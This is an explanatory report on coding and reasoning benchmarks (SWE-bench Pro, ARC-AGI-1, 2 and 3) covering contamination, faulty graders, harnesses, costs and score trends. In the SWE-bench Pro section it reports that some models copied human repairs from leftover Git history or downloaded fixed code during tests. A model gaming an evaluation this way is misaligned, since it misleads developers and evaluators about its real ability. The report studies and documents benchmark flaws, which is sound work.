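Deng and colleagues at Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 public tasks and 858 that Scale AI keeps private come from open-source projects. The other 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from 18 start-ups.

All the open-source projects use strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but the code is public, so companies could still use it.

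SWE-bench Pro excludes every task that could be fixed by changing only a few lines. Its human-written repairs average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Each project supplies no more than about 100 tasks, so skill with one codebase has little effect on the overall score.

To avoid unfair tests, human experts rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, including the names used in the tests. One task is to make the book catalogue Open Library look up missing details on Google Books, and its requirements specify the name of the new function and what to do if the search returns two books. Without the added requirements, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, which suggests that much of the difficulty of such tests can lie in guessing what they check for.

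Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported initial scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, while the top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But Scale AI had stopped each attempt after 50 turns or two dollars of computation. With looser limits, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 25.9% to 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. About 42% is therefore a fairer starting point for comparison with later scores.

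Scores on SWE-bench Pro then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 50% in November 2025, two months after the benchmark's release, scoring 51.6% in Anthropic's own run. Mythos Preview reached 77.8% in April 2026, and Mythos 5 reached 80.3% in June.

Those two scores come from Anthropic. Scale AI's own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, does not list the Mythos models, and its best score in autumn 2026 was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. In mid-September, the software vendor Morph reported on its page *SWE-bench Pro* that it had found no published Pro scores for three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

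### The audits of Pro

By then Pro had the same problems as Verified. The day after OpenAI recommended it, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described a Claude-assisted check of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task asks for a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another has a test that requires the wrong answer. The project's programmers had mistakenly made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and Scale AI had copied the tests from a version written before they noticed.

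Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, compared the graders' verdicts with its own and found that Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong repairs and rejected 24% of correct ones (The Machine Herald, 2026). If these rates held for every model, a system that got everything right would score 76%. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so either the 24% figure is too high or the strongest models are better than others at satisfying the graders, whether by skill, memory or copying.

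OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026 (date from Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

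OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests could reject a repair that followed the task description. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. The engineers most often cited tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

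Some models also found the answers during the test. Most projects track changes with Git, which stores every past version of the code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that the original harness reset the code to its old state but left the full history in place, including the human repair. A model could find the repair with a single command or download the repaired version from the internet.

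When CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% that Anthropic had reported, so that score probably did not depend on copying. Other results are harder to trust because some models copied repairs from the history. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index for this reason in mid-June 2026. Developers who still used the test had to patch it themselves, as *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) did that August.

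Artificial Analysis first replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE, which has 113 new tasks and hand-written graders that check what a program does rather than how it does it, according to Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a version of the index that contains neither DeepSWE nor any version of SWE-bench. Models still have plenty of room to improve on newer tests. Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, scored 95% on Verified and 80% on Pro, but 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, where project maintainers write the tasks and graders also check code quality.

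### Why the same models score lower on Pro

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Scale AI's leaderboard for Pro. The two common explanations for the 35-point gap are that Pro's tasks are harder and that models have memorised fewer of them. About six points of the gap come instead from Scale AI's harness, since Anthropic's own run on Pro scored 51.6%. The table uses the scores developers reported, which leave a gap of 29 points for Opus 4.5.

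| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 |

Two observations support the memory explanation. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair. Scores also fell further on the start-ups' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen. In Scale AI's capped runs, Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the private ones. But private business code may simply be harder to work with, which could also explain the drop.

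Memory could explain all 29 points only if it let Opus 4.5 solve about 60% of the Verified tasks it would otherwise have failed, and if the size of the repairs made no difference. But Deng and colleagues found that success fell sharply as the number of files grew. Faulty graders also account for some of the gap. At Datacurve's error rates, a score of 51.6% on Pro would correspond to about 64% correct repairs.

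Difficulty is therefore probably the largest part of the explanation. The table also supports this, since scores on Pro rose by 29 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5, about twice the rise on Verified. That makes it unlikely that coding gains came mostly from memorised answers to an old test, although copying from the project history could have inflated some of the rise on Pro.

Scale AI's 858 private tasks offer a cleaner check because they resemble the public ones but come from different projects. A model that scored much higher on the public set than on the private set would probably have learned the public tasks. Scale Labs does not publish results for the private tasks on its leaderboards.

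## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: abstract grid puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of small coloured puzzles that people can attempt with no training, unlike GPQA and SWE-bench, which are hard because few people have the training to do well on them. Language models scored close to zero on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the first set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and later added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to the name. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now maintains the benchmarks, tests commercial models on them and runs a yearly contest.

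### A small example

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a simple example with two-by-two grids. Each number stands for a colour, with 0 as the background, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
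| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| New grid | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the colour of its one coloured cell, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. The coloured cell is on the left in all three examples, so "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" also fits them, but it fails on the new grid, where the coloured cell is on the right.

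ARC-AGI puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts at each test grid. Random guessing therefore almost never works. Even a two-by-two grid can be filled in 10,000 ways, so two random guesses succeed 0.02% of the time.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

Researchers usually judge an AI system by its skill at a particular task, such as a board game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected that a developer with unlimited training data can bring a system to any level of skill, so the score may be a poor measure of the system's ability to learn. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns limited knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this standard, a student who learns a language in one year is more intelligent than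 one who takes ten to reach the same level.

The puzzles limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge or experience. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the solver typically sees two to five examples of it. The solver needs only the knowledge that small children have, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves.

Whether the puzzles are easy for people, as Chollet claims, depends on who is tested. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But when ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed an individual average of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1.

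### ARC-AGI-1: five slow years

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). In the first contest, held in 2020, no system based on neural networks got above 1%. The winner scored 20% with program search. This method tries combinations of grid operations from a fixed list, such as rotating, mirroring or recolouring, until one turns every example input into its output, then runs that combination on the new grid.

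Program search is limited because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. By early 2024, the contest record had slowly risen to about 34%. Developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime, but GPT-4o scored 5% when asked for the answers directly.

The 2024 contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. No team did, but the record on the private puzzles, which had taken five years to pass 50%, jumped to 55.5%. MindsAI set that record but declined to publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

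Both teams used test-time training. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed once its developer has finished training it. In test-time training, the system makes altered copies of each puzzle's examples, such as rotated or recoloured versions, and briefly trains the model on the enlarged set before asking for the answer. Each puzzle gets its own temporary version of the model. Without test-time training, no model that predicted the output grid directly scored above 11%.

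Ryan Greenblatt, another entrant, revived program search by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle. His system ran them on the puzzle's examples and had GPT-4o debug the most promising ones. It scored 43% on the semi-private set, the 100 unpublished puzzles that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%.

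### o3 and its cost

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the contest closed, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which it had tested on the semi-private set at two levels of computation. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with tokens calculated per puzzle.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
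|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half. At these prices, each additional puzzle it solved cost about $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Other published costs for the same runs differ widely because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first estimate of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the lower setting. That is about $17 per puzzle and implies a price of $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate for the lower setting on the semi-private set to about $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's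 price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table. The token counts and the ratio of 172 are more certain than the dollar amounts.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which is a legitimate use of them, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on the puzzles and scored 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The drop from the preview's 75.7% doesn't measure the effect of the training, because the released o3 was a different model with less computation available and returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles.

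No publicly available product in April 2025 matched the December scores. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Fable 5, have now scored exactly 98.5%, and none has scored higher. One or two faulty or ambiguous puzzles that every model misses would produce that pattern.

### How ARC-AGI-2 differs

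ARC Prize had been preparing a successor for years because ARC-AGI-1 had flaws. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 49% of the private puzzles were each solved by at least one entry in the 2020 contest, mostly through brute-force program search. Nearly half the test may therefore have rewarded raw computation.

The 100 private puzzles had also stayed the same through four contests, during which the organisers gave entrants roughly 10,000 scores. Each score reveals a little about the answers. If an entrant changes the answer to one puzzle and the score goes up, the new answer is right. Over thousands of submissions, teams can tune their systems to the puzzles without seeing them.

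ARC-AGI-2, released on 24 March 2025, keeps the format but drops every evaluation puzzle that an entry had solved in 2020. Its new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must stack shapes at the left or right edge depending on the colour of their outlines. In another, the solver must give each larger shape the colour of the small rectangle with the same number of holes.

To check that people could still solve the puzzles, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in San Diego and kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The 100% human score that ARC Prize reports follows from this rule, so it describes a small group rather than a typical person. If each of five people has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will succeed 91% of the time.

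Individuals averaged 60%, according to the launch announcement. Chollet and colleagues later reported 66% when counting by test grid and 75% when averaging by puzzle. People took an average of 2.7 minutes on each puzzle they solved, and neither their occupation nor their experience with maths or programming clearly predicted their scores.

AI scores fell far more than human scores between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The average human score fell from 64.2% to 60%, while ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview, at its lower setting, would fall from 75.7% to about 4%. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the best commercial models scored 3%, below the 5% that Chollet and colleagues consider the minimum meaningful score.

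### From 3% to 95.8%

All scores below are on the semi-private set of 120 puzzles. The December 2025 rows come from ARC Prize's review of that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2025), and the 2026 rows come from its results page.

| Published | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
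| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The 54% score belongs to a separate series because the AI company Poetiq had wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in extra software. With that software, the top score passed 50% within nine months of the benchmark's release. Models on their own passed 50% some time between December 2025 and June 2026, and passed 90% by 9 July 2026, less than 16 months after the benchmark's release.

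Poetiq's harness is an example of a refinement loop, the technique that ARC Prize considered the main advance of 2025. The system proposes a solution, often as a short program or a set of written instructions, and tests it on the puzzle's examples. It then uses the errors to revise the solution, repeating until it reproduces every example. Jeremy Berman, a contest entrant, used a loop to refine instructions in plain English. Another entrant, E. Pang, used one to refine Python programs and build a library of useful pieces of code.

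Grid puzzles suit this technique because the examples already provide an exact check. But a wrong rule can pass that check, as the mistaken rule about the left column does with all three examples in the two-by-two puzzle above. A loop that found that rule first would stop there and give a wrong answer.

Refinement also costs money. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Reasoning models appear to refine their answers internally too, since their written reasoning often shows them checking an idea, finding that it fails and trying another. They can use far more reasoning than a puzzle needs. *ARC Prize 2025* gives an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Google's Deep Think mode solved with 138,000.

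By November 2026, ARC-AGI-2 no longer separated the leading models. The five best releases scored within two points of each other, a difference of fewer than three puzzles, which gives about 0.96 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index. It still separated smaller models well. Among those ARC Prize listed in October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini 49.3% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 1.9%.

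### The contest for small offline systems

ARC Prize's contests on Kaggle form a separate series because entrants can't call a commercial model over the internet. In 2025 each entry had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, about three minutes per puzzle. Those limits kept the computing cost at around 20 cents per puzzle. Half of the puzzles were semi-private and were used for a live leaderboard. The other half were private and decided the final ranking. The organisers scored entries on the private half only once, after the contest had closed, so that repeated scores couldn't leak information about it.

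The 2025 winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA, scored 24.03%. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by commercial standards. They combined test-time training with a large supply of synthetic puzzles, which a program or a model generates in the style of the real ones. Synthetic puzzles matter because the current public training set has 1,000 puzzles, which is tiny for machine learning. A team had already published 400,000 synthetic puzzles during the 2024 contest, and Michael Hodel had written code that generates endless new instances of the original 400 training puzzles.

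In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, raised the winning score to 91.25% on the private set, and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the 4 December results. The rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page again barred internet access and required prize-winners to publish their code. Entrants may start from openly released models, as NVIDIA's team did, so the 67-point gain may come partly from better starting models and partly from better methods.

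Combining different methods helped throughout the contests. In 2020 the entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, while the best single entry solved 20%. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program-search system with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVIDIA's winning system from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the program-search system must have solved puzzles that the neural network missed.

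### What unpublished puzzles can rule out

In late 2025 ARC Prize began to doubt that high scores on its puzzles still measured what Chollet had intended. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff found the phrase "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)" in the model's reasoning. The model had correctly used ARC's arbitrary pairing of numbers with colours, though it had received only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. It must have been trained on ARC material and recognised the format from the numbers alone.

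Knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle, but a model that has learned the colour code has probably also been trained on many of the public puzzles, their solutions and discussions of both, which would help it predict the kinds of rule a new puzzle uses. *ARC Prize 2025* describes this as a new form of overfitting, in which a model does well on unseen puzzles because they closely resemble ones it was trained on. Chollet and his co-authors believed that this overfitting was helping models on both versions of the test, but they could not tell how much, or whether developers had caused it deliberately.

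Keeping puzzles private guards against memorised answers, though less reliably for the semi-private set. ARC Prize matched that set in difficulty to the contest's private set, with average human scores within one percentage point of each other. Chen's offline system scored 91.25% on the private set, which no outside company had ever received. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are evidently possible without leaked puzzles, so leakage is not needed to explain the 95.8% on the semi-private set, though it could still account for a few points.

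Keeping evaluation puzzles private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. ARC Prize deliberately made its public and private evaluation sets alike so that scores on them would be comparable, but this also lets developers prepare for the private puzzles by training on public and synthetic ones. Chen's result doesn't rule out such preparation, because contest systems can also train on similar puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers replaced the grid format with interactive games.

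The amount of practice matters because, under Chollet's definition, a system that needs more practice to reach the same accuracy is less intelligent. A person solves these puzzles after a short tutorial. A system trained on 400,000 similar puzzles may be just as accurate but have learned far less efficiently, and the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't reflect that difference.

Systems that start with almost no knowledge come closer to what François Chollet designed ARC to measure. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and revises its own answer up to 16 times, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got 44% and 7% by training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on the ARC puzzles alone. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the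 public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by December 2026. These scores are well below those of the commercial models, but they are rising too.

A solver may produce a correct grid using a shortcut that works only for that grid. *PotARCin* (2026) tests for this on ARC-AGI-1 by checking whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it across closely related puzzles.

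## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no worked examples and isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver gets worked examples and knows what to produce. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. On 2 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% with one of ARC Prize's two official harnesses and 62.7% with the other.

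### How the games work

The benchmark has 135 games, according to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Of these, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Each game has at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

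In the public game LS20, the player carries a symbol and must make it match a target by touching markers that change it. Each level limits the player's energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things out.

The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To make sure luck was not enough, ARC Prize ran random play for a million steps and required that it beat no level after the tutorial.

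ARC Prize also paid members of the public in San Francisco to play each game once, with about ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% human score follows from this rule. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the public games add up to 342 attempts, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players of R11L finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35.

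### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions a system needs compared with people, a metric called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If people need h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the level score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and a level the system doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason or run code for as long as it likes between moves. The equation printed in the technical paper puts the square outside the bracket, which would allow a level score of 132%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about one of the harnesses that outside researchers built, gives the version above from the official scoring program, and it matches the 115% maximum that ARC Prize states elsewhere.

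ARC Prize sets h to the median action count of the first-time players who finished the level, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even. Two people finished the last level of BP35, so h there is the higher of their two counts.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores. The table shows the calculation for an invented game with three levels.

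| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 3 |

The weighted total is 1 + 0.5 + 3.45 = 4.95. Dividing it by the sum of the weights, 6, gives 82.5%. If the system had never finished level 3, it would have scored 1.5/6, or 25%.

Because of the squaring, a system can finish every level of every game and still score low. If it took twice as many actions as people, it would score 25%. Scores below 1%, however, suggest unfinished games. A system that finished only the tutorial of each six-level game would score 4.8% at human pace and about 0.2% at five times as many actions, the point at which ARC Prize stops a run to save money. The launch scores are therefore consistent with models that barely got through some tutorials.

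### Why the launch scores differ

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists scores of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. ARC Prize's headline figure of 0.26% was therefore GPT-5.4's score, not the highest.

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline for each level changed from the second-best human player to the median player, and the cap on a level score rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize had found that one lucky early choice could set a baseline that other players had no fair chance of matching. It estimated that the new rule raised scores by about half a percentage point.

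The April version of the technical paper gives 0.50% for Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.20% for GPT-5.4. The rule change can't fully explain the new scores, because a more generous rule can't lower a score and GPT-5.4's fell. ARC Prize may have rerun the models, and it updated 15 of the public games on the day it changed the rule. With scores this low, the differences amount to a few tutorial levels.

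### Scores with two harnesses

Until September, ARC Prize tested every model with one minimal harness, which it now calls the standard harness. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. Anything the model needs later must be in that reply. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize added for GPT-6 Astra, instead uses each AI company's own memory features for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the record of the game grows too long, the model summarises it and continues.

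The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The March, June and November standard scores come from The Decoder, Karten's *Continual Harness* (2026) and Faisal. Most of the others come from ARC Prize's results page, which does not list the harness. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since its standard score is 81.2%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
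|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| 30 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On 2 September, just over five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, GPT-6 Astra passed 50% with both harnesses and 90% with the adapter. Models had taken almost 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2. By early December, no model had reached 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

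The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including the site's own launch coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a gain of 55 points in eight weeks.

The choice of harness also changes the ranking. With the adapter, the four most recent models in the table are within three points of each other and GPT-6.2 Astra leads. With the standard harness, they span 31 points and Fable 5.2 leads by 11.

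Smaller models remain far behind. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. The standard run cost $48,090 at medium effort but only $26,098 at maximum, because the model finished games in fewer moves when it reasoned more. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817.

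That is still about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $130 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $20 per game. RHAE measures only how many moves a player uses, not what the play costs. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

The adapter came from a dispute in July. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games, so they read through its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness made the model forget.

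The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not its plans, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, too few for a level that takes people 50 moves.

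OpenAI then ran the same model with the settings it uses in its own products, which retain the model's reasoning and summarize earlier context instead of deleting it. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported. The Decoder also says ARC Prize may have connected to GPT-5.6 Sol through an older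 interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, part of the jump from 7.78% to 30.16% in July came from the connection rather than the better model.

### Outside harnesses on the public games

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went much further than OpenAI's two settings. Its harness has the model write its theory of the game as a computer program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and a move.

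The harness replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong prediction, so the model can correct its theory. The model can then search inside the program for a winning sequence of moves, which does not lower its score because the search makes no moves in the real game. When the model plays the sequence, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

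Zeng and colleagues tested models available before GPT-6. With the basic official harness, they scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the 25 public games. Ordinary coding harnesses, which let a model keep notes and run code, closed about half the gap to the human baseline.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
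| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

They also removed parts of Schema one at a time and reran Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games, where the full harness scored 72.9%. Writing the theory in prose instead of code lowered the score to 58.8%, removing the search lowered it to 59.2%, and removing the check during play lowered it to 52.4%. In LS20, the version without that check treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

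NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public games in August, using Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, AVO. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up software for graphics processors, and changed only the tools and scoring to adapt it to ARC-AGI-3.

Scores on the public games are weaker evidence than scores on the semi-private ones because harness designers can study the public games first. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize describes the public games as much easier than the semi-private ones in its technical paper, but as harder in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones support the paper's description.

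Schema also did well on other tests, so it probably doesn't work only because its designers knew the ARC-AGI-3 games. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, it solved 19 of the 21 public games in DiG-bench, a separate set of text games with hidden rules, while the basic harness solved 11. At maximum effort, Schema solved all 21 and the basic harness solved 19.

### Missing ability or missing memory

ARC Prize tested models without special harnesses to see how they handle problems nobody has prepared them for, as people do when they walk into the test centre. A harness full of strategies would make the score partly a measure of its designers' intelligence. Using the same prompt for every model also makes companies' results comparable.

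Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other games. On a version of the game TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones.

Later results count against that conclusion. Fable 5 with Schema and Opus 5 with AVO both finished all 25 public games, including BP35, although both setups used stronger models and had access to the games during development.

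The comparison with a person walking into the test centre is also an argument against the standard harness, because human testers remember what they were thinking one move ago. A model on the standard harness keeps only what it wrote down, so its score partly measures how well it takes notes. The adapter is the fairer test of what people can do with a model they buy, because customers can use the same memory features.

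But missing memory explains only part of the early failure, because the newer models were also better at these games. GPT-5.6 Sol had both memory settings in OpenAI's run and still scored below the average tester. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra had the same kind of memory and scored 99.95%, though on the semi-private games. Scores on the standard harness also rose from 7.78% to 81.2% in four months, even though the models still lost their hidden reasoning after every move.

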